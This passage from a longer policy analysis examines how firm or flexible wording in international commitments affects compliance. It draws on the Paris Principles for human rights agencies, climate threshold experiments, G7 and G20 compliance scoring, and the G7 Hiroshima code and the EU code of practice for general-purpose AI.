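Chile set up its agency in 2009. Linos and Pegram chose it as a hard case because most of Chile's neighbours had ombudsmen, which gave Chile another model to copy. Chile followed the Principles instead. The new institute had representatives from civil society, a mandate to work with international organisations and the job of bringing Chilean law into line with human rights treaties. All three features have firm wording in the Principles and were rare in the region.

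Chile's human rights agency did not get the power to hear individual complaints. The minister Antonio Viera-Gallo defended the omission by pointing out that this power was "not indispensable" under the Paris Principles, a UN text. A UN human rights representative objected that the agency would be the only one of its kind in Latin America without it. The head of a university human rights centre argued that Chile should not apply the Principles so strictly. Campaigners thus argued against following the Principles closely, because their region already had a higher standard.

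The word "may" gave the minister an argument, but it probably did not create the opposition to the agency. Conservatives had held the agency up for years because they feared it would reopen the crimes of the Pinochet dictatorship. The minister's second reason was that public prosecutors already handled such cases. If the Principles had used "shall", he would have had to explain why Chile was falling short of them. That would have been harder, though he might have done it anyway.

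### What else could explain the result

The most serious alternative explanation is that governments copied a model and paid little attention to the wording. Safeguards common among ombudsmen but rare in commissions were more likely to get flexible wording or none. A government that simply copied the French or Australian commission would therefore have adopted many of the firmly worded safeguards and skipped many of the others. The Chilean debate shows that at least some politicians read the wording closely, but not how many.

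A network of human rights agencies also graded institutions on the firm provisions. It gave an "A" to those that had all the firmly recommended safeguards, which brought status and speaking rights in some UN bodies. Linos and Pegram suspect that these grades helped the firm provisions spread, so the study may have measured the combined effect of firm wording and outside grading. The two are hard to separate even in principle, because a grader can assess a "shall" much more consistently than a "may".

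Some smaller doubts remain. Experts rated the firm safeguards slightly more important, but Linos and Pegram asked them in 2013, when the Principles could already have influenced their views. The study has more than 1,500 data points but only 22 provisions, so a few unusual provisions could skew the results, although the results held when Linos and Pegram left out the outliers. They also measured what governments wrote into the agencies' charters rather than what the agencies did.

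The analysis excludes countries that never created an agency. Linos and Pegram found tentative evidence that China, Iran and Pakistan might have created one sooner if the firm wording had been looser, which reflects the familiar tradeoff between firm wording and participation.

The result applies best to AI clauses about what kind of institution governments should build. If a future summit text listed the powers that every AI safety institute "shall" have, such as access to models before release, more governments would probably write those powers into law than if the text used "may".

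The result applies less well to duties that could put a country or company behind its rivals, since having a human rights agency doesn't put a country at a competitive disadvantage. Linos and Pegram expect effects at least as large in other fields, because states have more reason to punish a broken arms or trade agreement than another country's abuses at home. But parties that watch each other can also relax their standards together, as AI companies do when they make their safeguards conditional on what competitors release.

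The firm wording in Paris survived because governments weren't paying attention. Drafters of AI agreements also cannot easily repeat this, because governments are watching AI.

### One round with a known threshold

Wording is only one of the things that could make parties keep a promise. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment on whether parties cooperate better when they know exactly how much effort will prevent a disaster. In groups of ten, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played a game for real money. Ten groups played each of the game's four versions, and the instructions did not mention climate change.

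Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each, and players kept the value of any chips they held back. Every chip contributed paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Each player also had €20 that could not be spent on chips, so that nobody would lose money overall.

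Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, which were not binding.

Suppose nine players contribute 15 chips each, which makes 135. The table shows what the tenth player ends up with, leaving out the €20.

| Tenth player's chips | Group total | Value of chips kept | Return from the project | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
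| 15 | 150 | €5.00 | €7.50 | None | €12.50 |
| 14 | 149 | €6.00 | €7.45 | €15 | −€1.55 |
| 10 | 145 | €10.00 | €7.25 | €15 | €2.25 |
| 0 | 135 | €11.00 | €6.75 | €15 | €2.75 |

Holding back the fifteenth chip saves the player €1 but costs them more than €15. Contributing nothing is the best way to cheat, but it still leaves the player €9.75 worse off than paying a fair share. Nobody needs to enforce the agreement, because each player's own contribution decides whether the group succeeds.

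By the same arithmetic, a player who expects the others to fall short should contribute nothing, and if everyone thinks that way, each ends up with −€4. The players need to convince one another that they will pay, and pledges are an effective way to do that.

Eight of the ten groups reached 150. The other two each failed because one player contributed far less than pledged. When players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded.

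### When the threshold could be anywhere

In a third version, a computerised spinning wheel picked a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 after everyone had contributed. The average group total fell from 151 chips to 77. Nine of the ten groups had no chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance. The result was almost as bad in the fourth version, in which both the threshold and the loss were uncertain.

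The reason is that no single chip now determines whether the group avoids disaster. Once a group has contributed 100 chips, each additional chip lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point. The player who contributes it gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the project's return, but an expensive chip costs €1. The ten players together gain €2 from the same chip, so the group would do best if everyone contributed all 20 of their chips, yet each player does better by holding back the expensive ones. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

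Players proposed and pledged more when the threshold was uncertain, but contributed less. With a known threshold, they proposed an average group target of 152 chips, pledged 14.7 each and contributed 15.1. With an uncertain one, they proposed 166, pledged 15.8 and contributed 7.7. When the threshold was uncertain, 82% gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2% when it was known.

These broken pledges met nearly all of the five-part test. Each had an owner, an act, an exact number and a set time for payment, and the computer showed everyone the result. Players broke even precise promises when keeping them cost more than they stood to gain. But the players were anonymous, so breaking a promise did not damage their reputations, whereas a government or company would have somewhat more to lose.

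### How narrow the range has to be

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much uncertainty this kind of cooperation can survive. With the prices in their game, players have a reason to do their share as long as the range of possible thresholds is no wider than:

> loss ÷ (cost of an expensive chip − its return) = 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

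The researchers tested the prediction with three new ranges and added two sets of results from 2012, covering 500 students in all. The third column shows what an expensive chip, which costs €1, is worth to the player who contributes it when it can affect the outcome.

| Threshold | Width of range | Value of a chip to its giver | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Average group total | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
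|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 117 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 113 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version still had a 30% to 80% chance of escaping the loss. At 140–160, no group had any chance. Better science can therefore bring almost no benefit until it narrows the range enough, and then a great deal. It does raise contributions before that point, but in these games the extra chips did not prevent any disasters.

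Real parties learn about a danger gradually, but players in Barrett and Dannenberg's one-round games could not. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six play ten rounds, and narrowed the range of possible thresholds halfway through for some groups. The table compares the groups at a threshold of $120, the midpoint of every range.

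| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| $0–$240 throughout | 30% |
| $0–$240, then $84–$156 | 40% |
| $0–$240, then $108–$132 | 70% |

The late, narrow warning seems to have rescued many groups, but each version had only ten groups, so the improvement from 30% to 70% could be chance. Even after that warning, only two of the ten groups contributed the $132 needed to be completely safe. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite research in which an uncertain threshold produced more cooperation than no threshold, so a rough estimate of danger is still useful.

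### Grading one another's pledges

Public pressure might make up for a threshold that players can't know. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (2016), with 195 students in groups of five. The game resembled the Paris climate agreement, under which countries set their own targets and then review one another's progress. Players proposed a group target, pledged chips and contributed in two stages. A group that gave 50 chips or fewer was sure to suffer the loss. Above 50, the risk fell steadily to zero at 100 chips, which was everything the players had.

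In three of the four versions, players graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as German schools do. They did so after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's money.

Review had a clearer effect on what players promised than on what they contributed. Players proposed an average target of 79 chips without a review, and about 92 when they knew that a review would follow the pledges or come at the end. Pledges rose too, though the evidence for this is weaker. Contributions barely changed when the review came early or in the middle. With a review at the end, they were 19% higher than with none, and the average risk of disaster was 62% instead of 84%. That gain would be useful if real, but it falls just short of the usual standards of statistical significance.

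The grades help explain why timing might matter. When players graded one another right after the pledges, those who promised more got better grades, since there was nothing else to judge. When the review came at the end, players who had promised more got worse grades than others who had contributed the same amount.

A few low contributors could still make a group fail. The 11 most successful groups had almost no players who contributed five chips or fewer in the first stage, while the six that failed completely had between one and two on average. The other players in those six groups saw the low contributions and cut their own in the second stage.

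Most outside reviews of AI companies' safety frameworks resemble the early kind of grading. SaferAI, for instance, scores what companies have written. Judging by this experiment, such scores will improve the documents more than the companies' conduct. Checking, after a model's release, whether the company did what its framework required has a better chance of changing its conduct.

### How well the games fit AI

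Experts do not know where the danger from AI begins, and most can't assign probabilities to a range of possible thresholds. Barrett and Dannenberg's players never faced this much uncertainty. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, a related experiment, every group succeeded when players knew the threshold, and uncertainty reduced success most when players did not know the probabilities either.

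Under Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a larger loss makes cooperation possible over a wider range of thresholds. In their game, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would have given players a reason to cooperate even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. If governments believed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, they might cooperate despite knowing little about where the threshold lies. But all the players accepted that the loss was real, and governments do not agree that AI poses such a danger.

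The small number of leading AI developers should make cooperation easier, since each one's conduct matters more. Inequality between them need not prevent it. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier game in which rich players used pledges to signal that they would contribute more than poor ones, and groups that could do this avoided disaster much more often. In all these games, however, contributions add up, so a generous player can make up for a stingy one. AI safety may not work that way, because if one developer releases a dangerous model, extra testing by the others does not make it safe.

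Players in the threshold games gain nothing from another player's failure, but AI developers can also gain by getting ahead of one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs closer to those of AI developers. In every round, a player earns more by developing unsafely, whatever the other player does. If there were no danger, two unsafe players would earn 68 points each over a whole race, and two safe players would earn 59 each. Unsafe development carries a risk of losing everything, but the players gain by agreeing to be safe only if that risk exceeds about 13%.

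Cheating on an AI agreement is also much harder to see than cheating in a laboratory game. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that their players could see every contribution perfectly and in the same units, which countries cannot do even with climate pledges. The speed of detection may matter as much as its accuracy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines how hardware could verify AI agreements, models a state that is tempted to break one to win the AI race. Under one set of assumptions, breaking the agreement would be worthwhile only if the state put its odds of winning at three to one or better. Those odds improve the longer a breach goes unnoticed.

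Writing a number into an agreement does not solve the problem of an uncertain threshold. Governments put a limit of 2°C into the Copenhagen climate accord in 2009, but Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that it did little for the negotiations because scientists could not show that disaster began there. Negotiators can, however, create a loss that begins at a line they choose. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, whose trade restrictions made staying outside the treaty costly. An AI agreement could similarly bar from its members' markets any developer that trained a model above a stated amount of computation without outside testing. Everyone would know exactly where the threshold was, though members would still need to detect the training run and be willing to refuse the product.

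## Compliance with G7 and G20 commitments

Research groups at the University of Toronto have scored compliance with the G7's summit promises every year since 1996 and with the G20's since 2008. The G7 consists of seven rich democracies and the EU, and the G20 adds large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. Like the AI summit declarations, their promises are not legally binding.

There is only weak evidence that precise wording, such as deadlines, numbers or named bodies, improves compliance with promises. In the largest G20 study, promises with a specific date scored lower.

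### From a communiqué to a percentage

The researchers first divide a summit's texts into separate commitments. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) defines a commitment as a discrete, measurable promise of future action that politically binds the members themselves. Sentences that only "welcome" or "urge" something don't count. In practice, coders apply this definition loosely. For example, the list in Kirton (2025), *G7 AI Governance*, counts "We recognize the need to respect intellectual property rights" as one of the 47 commitments in the G7's 2025 statement on AI.

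The 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, produced 148 commitments, and the G7 group's volunteers chose 20 to assess. They mainly look for important commitments from across the agenda, but they may also favour ones that members can keep within a year and that leave good public evidence.

Each member then gets one of three scores:

- **+1** for full or nearly full compliance
- **0** for partial compliance or work in progress
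- **−1** for failure, for action against the promise, or when a thorough search finds no evidence

The researchers convert an average score to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100, so a score of 0 becomes 50%.

The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the G7 an overall score of 80% for the year to June 2026. But only 106 of the 160 individual scores, or 66%, were for full compliance. Another 45 were for partial compliance and nine were for failure.

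A government can also get the top score without changing anything. Analysts do not require proof that it acted because of the summit, and if it had already done what the leaders promised, it only has to avoid undoing it. The scores therefore do not measure how deep a promise was in Downs and colleagues' sense.

### Scoring a promise on AI for small firms

One of the 20 commitments was to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for small and medium-sized firms, including support for access to computing power and digital infrastructure. Leaders set no amount, deadline or checker. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the EU each scored +1, while Japan and the United States scored 0:

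> (6 × 1 + 2 × 0) ÷ 8 = 0.75
>
> (0.75 + 1) ÷ 2 × 100 = 87.5%, reported as 88%

To choose between 0 and +1, analysts have to supply the standard that the leaders left out. Their guidelines for a similar promise, on skills for jobs in quantum technology, show how much they add. Leaders had promised to "support initiatives, exchange best practices and promote workforce development policies" for women and communities left behind by globalisation. For a +1, a member had to do all of the following:

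- address both groups
- take at least three strong actions, of at least two of the three promised kinds
- support at least three of four areas, such as apprenticeships and mentorship

Substantial funding counts as a strong action, and a conference that starts nothing new as a weak one. None of these thresholds comes from the leaders' text. The evidence can also be only loosely related to the promise. For Canada, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen list a grant of about 656,000 Canadian dollars to make workplaces more inclusive for women with episodic disabilities, which has no obvious link to quantum technology.

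The AI promise was probably easier to keep, because a government can "sustain" investments by continuing to fund existing programmes. The Global Governance Program classifies "sustain" as a verb that commits governments to no more than before.

### High scores for digital promises

The other AI commitment assessed from Kananaskis, on using AI in energy systems and supply chains, also scored 88%. The six digital commitments (two on AI, three on quantum technology and one on digital divides) averaged 91%, compared with 76% for the other 14.

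The longer record is less clear. Kirton reports average compliance of 92% with the four AI commitments assessed from the 2018 to 2023 summits, compared with 78% for all G7 commitments. In *G7 France*, Scott finds average compliance of 74% with a broader group of 22 commitments on digital technology, AI and quantum, slightly below the 78% for all commitments. The 74% average is hard to reconcile with Scott's yearly scores, none of which is below 72% and three of which are above 90%.

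The wording of Kirton's four AI commitments does little to explain their scores:

| Summit | Promise | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote workforce development and reskilling | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | "Continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | "Aim to rally all partners" around a human-centred approach to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Have ministers set up a process for discussing generative AI by the end of the year | 100% |

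The Hiroshima and Biarritz promises both got full marks for compliance, even though the Hiroshima promise states who must do what by when and the Biarritz promise contains almost nothing an outsider could check.

At Kananaskis, the lowest-scoring promise was to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets, with criteria for a minimum standard. It was one of the few assessed promises with a definite product. No member fully complied, and the average score was 31%. All eight members got full marks on the promise to take "actions that support biological diversity", which governments can satisfy in many ways.

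But the G7 did keep several specific promises on AI that were not among the 20 assessed commitments. Leaders had asked for a work plan on AI and energy by the end of 2025, and ministers adopted one in Toronto at the end of October. Leaders had also promised a blueprint to help small firms adopt AI, and a G7 (2025) ministerial statement recommended actions in December. Both promises required officials to write a document, which is easier than changing what companies or governments do.

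### What goes with better compliance

The Toronto researchers use the term *compliance catalysts* for features of a promise that might help members keep it, such as a timetable, a numerical target or a named organisation. Coders record whether each feature is present. Kirton and Cormier (2015) thought the evidence increasingly favoured two of them, a one-year timetable and a reference to the main international organisation in the field.

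The largest of the later studies offers little evidence that deadlines improve compliance. Kirton and Rapson's *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* analysed 5,407 scores for 277 G20 commitments made from 2008 to 2018, controlling for the year and the size of each member's economy. Compliance was about 15 percentage points lower when a commitment included a specific date. It was about 12 points higher with firm verbs such as "pledge" than with softer ones such as "support", and about 4 points higher if ministers had met on the same subject.

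Kirton and Rapson's model explains only about 7% of the variation in scores. They conclude that compliance may depend mostly on things outside the G20's control.

Other studies used smaller samples. *Multiple Regressions on G7/8 Compliance Catalysts* (Bracht and Nguyen, 2018) started with 477 commitments, which became 243 data points after transformation. Its companion, *Multiple Regressions on G20 Compliance Catalysts* (Bracht and Nguyen, 2018), started with 151 commitments and ended with 59 data points. On climate, *Improving G7 Performance on Climate Change* (Warren, 2021) compared average scores for 92 G7 commitments, and *Creating Compliance with G20 and G7 Climate Change Commitments* (Kirton, Warren and Rapson, 2021) did the same for 37 G20 commitments.

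| Study | Deadline | Numerical target | Main international organisation named | Firm verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirton and Rapson, G20 | 15 points lower | Not reported | Not reported | 12 points higher |
| Bracht and Nguyen, G7 and G8 | Multi-year: weak sign of higher compliance in one model only | No clear effect | Mixed | Not reported |
| Bracht and Nguyen, G20 | One-year: no clear effect; multi-year: lower | No clear effect | Mixed | Not reported |
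| Warren, G7 climate (average 73%) | One-year: 74%; multi-year: 72% | 73% | 77%, including references to the Paris Agreement | 75%, against 72% for softer verbs |
| Kirton and colleagues, G20 climate (average 69%) | Higher for deadlines within six months | Not reported | 85%, about 10 points higher | 77%, about 10 points higher |

Numerical targets have no clear effect in any of these studies. In *G7 France*, Kulik is more positive about targets in gender commitments, where they were among the features associated with the highest compliance. But average compliance was only three points higher for gender commitments with any catalyst than for those with none.

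The results for commitments that name an organisation are fragile. When Kirton and colleagues also counted agreements and initiatives under the UN climate convention, average compliance fell from 85% to 68%. In Bracht and Nguyen's regressions, the main estimate for naming such an organisation is negative in the G7 and positive in the G20, and in each case a squared term has the opposite sign. Kokotsis found in *G7 France* that compliance with energy commitments referring to outside agencies was 78%, lower than for those with firm verbs (86%) or soft verbs (81%).

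Firm verbs are the feature most consistently linked to higher compliance, though the differences are sometimes small and the G20 climate result comes from only 21 commitments. But a promise with a firm verb can still be vague. The Global Governance Program classes "promote" and "enhance" as firm, and two of the promises with perfect scores in 2025 were to "promote" investment in quantum technology and to "enhance" border management. Leaders may also use firm verbs for things they already intend to do.

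### Which promises get dates and which get scored

Kirton and Rapson suggest that dated promises score lower because a date makes compliance harder. A date may also make failure easier to see. A government that promises to "promote" investment can point to almost any new programme, but if it promises a result by June, assessors can check whether it delivered. Dated promises could therefore score lower even if governments worked equally hard on dated and undated ones.

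The scoring rules add to this effect. If leaders promise $100 billion over five years, analysts expect $20 billion in the first year and assign each member a share. A promise to "increase support" sets no minimum amount.

Negotiators also choose which promises get dates. If they gave dates mainly to easy promises, dated promises should score higher, but in the G20 they did not. Negotiators may instead set distant dates for large, difficult goals and short deadlines for simple tasks such as writing a plan. That would fit the better results for short deadlines in the climate studies, but it would also mean the deadlines did not cause those results.

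In *Do Ambitious G7 Commitments Secure Less Compliance?*, Burton (2016) examined 108 commitments from six summits and found a strong correlation of −0.78 between ambition and compliance. She counted a commitment as more ambitious if it specified a result as well as an action. The 2015 summit had the highest compliance and the lowest ambition, and the 2010 summit had the reverse. Burton warns that other causes, such as changes in subject, could explain the pattern, but it would also be expected if high compliance scores often reflect shallow promises.

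The Global Governance Program reports the opposite for 2025, with interim compliance of 78% for ambitious commitments and 35% for unambitious ones. The second figure is misleading because the programme halved the scores of unambitious commitments as a penalty. Before that, they averaged about 70%. The remaining gap of eight points is based on only 20 commitments, and the programme judged their ambition mainly by their verbs.

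The choice of commitments to assess can also distort the results. *G20 Compliance on Commitments by Catalyst Type* (Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov, 2018) lists 42 G20 commitments with numerical targets, of which analysts had assessed only two. The average compliance for those two, about 61%, is almost no evidence about compliance with numerical targets in general.

Linos and Pegram's human rights study is better evidence on wording, because they asked the same yes-or-no question about firm and flexible provisions. The G7 and G20 scores are more useful for tracking one member or one subject over time than for judging how to word a commitment.

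### The Hiroshima code and its reports

In October 2023, the process that G7 leaders had started in Hiroshima produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code includes commitments on testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. It had no common way for companies to report how they were applying it until 2025, when the OECD introduced a questionnaire.

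Participation is voluntary, and developers describe their own practices. Their published answers give customers, researchers and regulators specific statements to check, which most summit declarations do not. But a company can answer every question and still have weak safeguards, because the framework sets no minimum standard.

The G7 has promised more to publicise the reporting framework than to check the answers companies give. In 2024, leaders said they would "work towards developing a brand" for organisations that voluntarily join the framework and implement it. The label could encourage more companies to report, but it could also make a company look safe just for reporting, unless someone checks its conduct. In 2025, leaders promised to "raise awareness" of the framework, and a single press release might be enough to fulfil that promise.

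The G7 also promised a guide for organisations that use AI, and later produced the *Toolkit for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises (SMEs) Deploying Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The toolkit adapts the principles behind the code for small firms and draws on a July 2025 workshop and a follow-up survey. It may help businesses that buy AI systems, but it does not test what the developers have reported.

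Shamir and Khullar (2025) criticised the Kananaskis leaders in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* for largely ignoring the governance of the most advanced models after the G7 had pioneered the code. Kirton's count supports this criticism. Only eight of the 47 commitments in the 2025 AI statement recognised any risks, compared with 21 of the 24 AI commitments from 2018.

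### Keeping track of the AI summits

The AI summits have no equivalent of the Toronto groups' annual reports. In February 2026, after the New Delhi summit, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups, said it would start tracking the summits' promises. Its *Building Momentum* says people must be able to state what governments and companies agreed at each of the four summits and "exactly where we stand on implementation". The Partnership planned to discuss progress at two UN meetings on AI in 2026.

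The announcement specifies who is responsible and what they will do, but gives no publication date or scoring method. If the tracker counts every sentence in which governments "recognise" something, it could report high compliance with promises that required nothing. Counting only promises that an outsider can check would leave little to score in the New Delhi declaration.

Company pledges are easier to track, as METR and The Midas Project showed with the safety frameworks promised in Seoul. A tracker could also cover the Seoul ministers' proposals on thresholds, though whoever runs it would have to decide whether an "ambition" counts as a promise.

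Governments could also report on themselves, as the G20 has promised to do. A policy brief for T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks that advises the G20, found that the G20's reporting had been less open and less focused on progress than leaders had promised. G20 promises that included some form of self-monitoring scored well in Larionova and colleagues' figures, at 82%, but analysts had assessed only four of them.

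## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Under the G7's Hiroshima code, AI developers describe their own safety practices and no authority checks the answers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers many of the same practices, but most of its safety duties have a responsible party, a deadline and a regulator who can check compliance. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the law behind it, the EU's AI Act, whether or not they sign.

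General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The Act puts extra duties on developers of models with *systemic risk*, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes such a risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train a model. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate other models as having systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

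Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act contains little detail on how to do this. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that lawmakers added general-purpose AI late in the legislative process and left the rules on it underspecified. The code was supposed to provide the missing detail.

### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

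The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts to write the code and chair four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included AI developers, campaigners, academics and copyright holders, who could comment at meetings or in writing. The Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* reports 354 written submissions on the first draft. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, two months late.

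No participant had a veto, so a company that disliked a deadline had to persuade the chairs to change it. But the chairs had to satisfy the Commission and a board of EU governments, which assessed the finished code.

Developers had much better access than other participants. They attended special workshops with the chairs, while campaign groups got one only after the third draft, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. At the ordinary meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. As the talks ended, the Commission let a few American companies see the latest version before anyone else, according to Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and he and Oueslati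 both wanted a strong code.

Companies could also threaten not to sign. The Commission wanted big American developers to sign as proof that its rules were workable, so this threat gave those developers some of the power of a veto. One campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials would not give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

### What the safety chapter requires

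The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its introduction repeatedly uses "Signatories recognise", the language of summit declarations, but the measures that follow mostly use "Signatories will" (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

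Each company must write a framework for managing four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. For each risk, the company defines *risk tiers*, levels of capability that call for certain safeguards. For example, a tier for cyberattacks might start when a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under its own criteria, with a safety margin.

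The company must also divide responsibility for these risks among its own people. It automatically satisfies this measure if it adopts the following arrangement:

- A board committee oversees how the company manages the risks.
- The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and does not run research or products.
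- A head of audit, or someone similar, tells the board whether the system works.

When a model is involved in a serious incident, the company has to send the AI Office a first report within a fixed number of days after learning of the model's involvement.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
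| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The AI Office also receives the framework and a report on each model, both unredacted except where national security law requires redaction. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

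### Three measures and the five-part test

| Measure | Owner | Act | Measure | Deadline | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a cybersecurity breach | The company, which must also assign the task internally | Send a report covering seven points | Any "serious" breach that the model led to or probably led to | Five days | AI Office |
| Outside evaluation | The company | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model | "Adequate" access, with at least 20 business days suggested for most tests | Before release | AI Office |
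| Risk tiers | The company | Define measurable tiers for each of the four risks | The company sets the levels | Two weeks before release at the latest | AI Office |

The promise on incidents meets every part of the test, although companies can miss the deadline in undefined "exceptional circumstances" and could argue about whether a breach is serious.

The code's promise on outside evaluation is much firmer than the one in the Paris Call, under which developers support testing "where appropriate". A company can skip outside evaluation only if the model is no riskier than one already considered safe, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The code suggests searching through a public call open for 20 business days. A half-hearted search might therefore excuse a company, but it would have to justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office.

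The word "appropriate" also appears dozens of times in the safety chapter, but the drafters defined it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. The AI Office can dispute a company's reading.

The public sees much less than the regulator. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the AI Office to know whether a company kept its promises.

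### Looser in March, partly firmer in July

The third draft was weaker than the second in several places. Corporate Europe Observatory compared the two drafts and obtained confidential papers in which companies had asked for changes.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that companies must check for | One of the "other types of risk for potential consideration" |
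| Data obtained from others | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
| Copyright infringement | A ban on infringing uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts to mitigate the risks" of infringing output |

Google and Microsoft had used identical words to ask for the change on discrimination. They also objected to the copyright measures, which they said reversed the burden of proof. According to someone at a non-profit who followed the talks, companies also resisted outside evaluation, but much less than they resisted the copyright rules.

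The American government was also pressing the Commission. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the weaker draft. He and other lawmakers had written to the Commission to protest.

The final text only partly continued this trend. In the copyright chapter, the chairs replaced "best efforts" with unqualified commitments, according to *The final general purpose AI code of practice*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. But they cut detail about what safety frameworks should contain and relied more on general principles, according to *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a guide by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Discrimination did not return to the list of risks that every company must cover, though companies have to consider it when they look for further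 risks.

Under a consensus rule like the one in Geneva, the companies that wanted "best efforts" could have blocked its removal.

### Signing one chapter of three

About 26 companies signed the code at first, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had shrunk to 21 full signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. The safety chapter applies to few of the signatories, since most do not make models with systemic risk.

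Meta's refusal to sign is weak evidence about the code's final wording. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the company announced its decision in February 2025, five months before there was a final text.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It therefore has to show in some other way that it obeys the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

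Because companies could sign individual chapters, xAI could join in part while the full signatories kept the same copyright duties. Anyone can see which chapters xAI rejected. If companies had been forced to accept all three chapters or none, xAI might have stayed out altogether, or the chairs might have loosened the copyright chapter for everyone to win its signature. In the Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, negotiators accommodated disagreement about companies by writing a looser clause for every party.

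Letting companies sign only some chapters works well here because opting out is inconvenient and does not remove their legal duty. Under a purely voluntary pledge, companies could sign the easy chapters and ignore the rest without consequence. Companies must also accept or reject each chapter as a whole, so one that objects only to outside evaluation has to accept it or give up the entire safety chapter. This makes it harder to opt out over small objections, which is probably good for the text.

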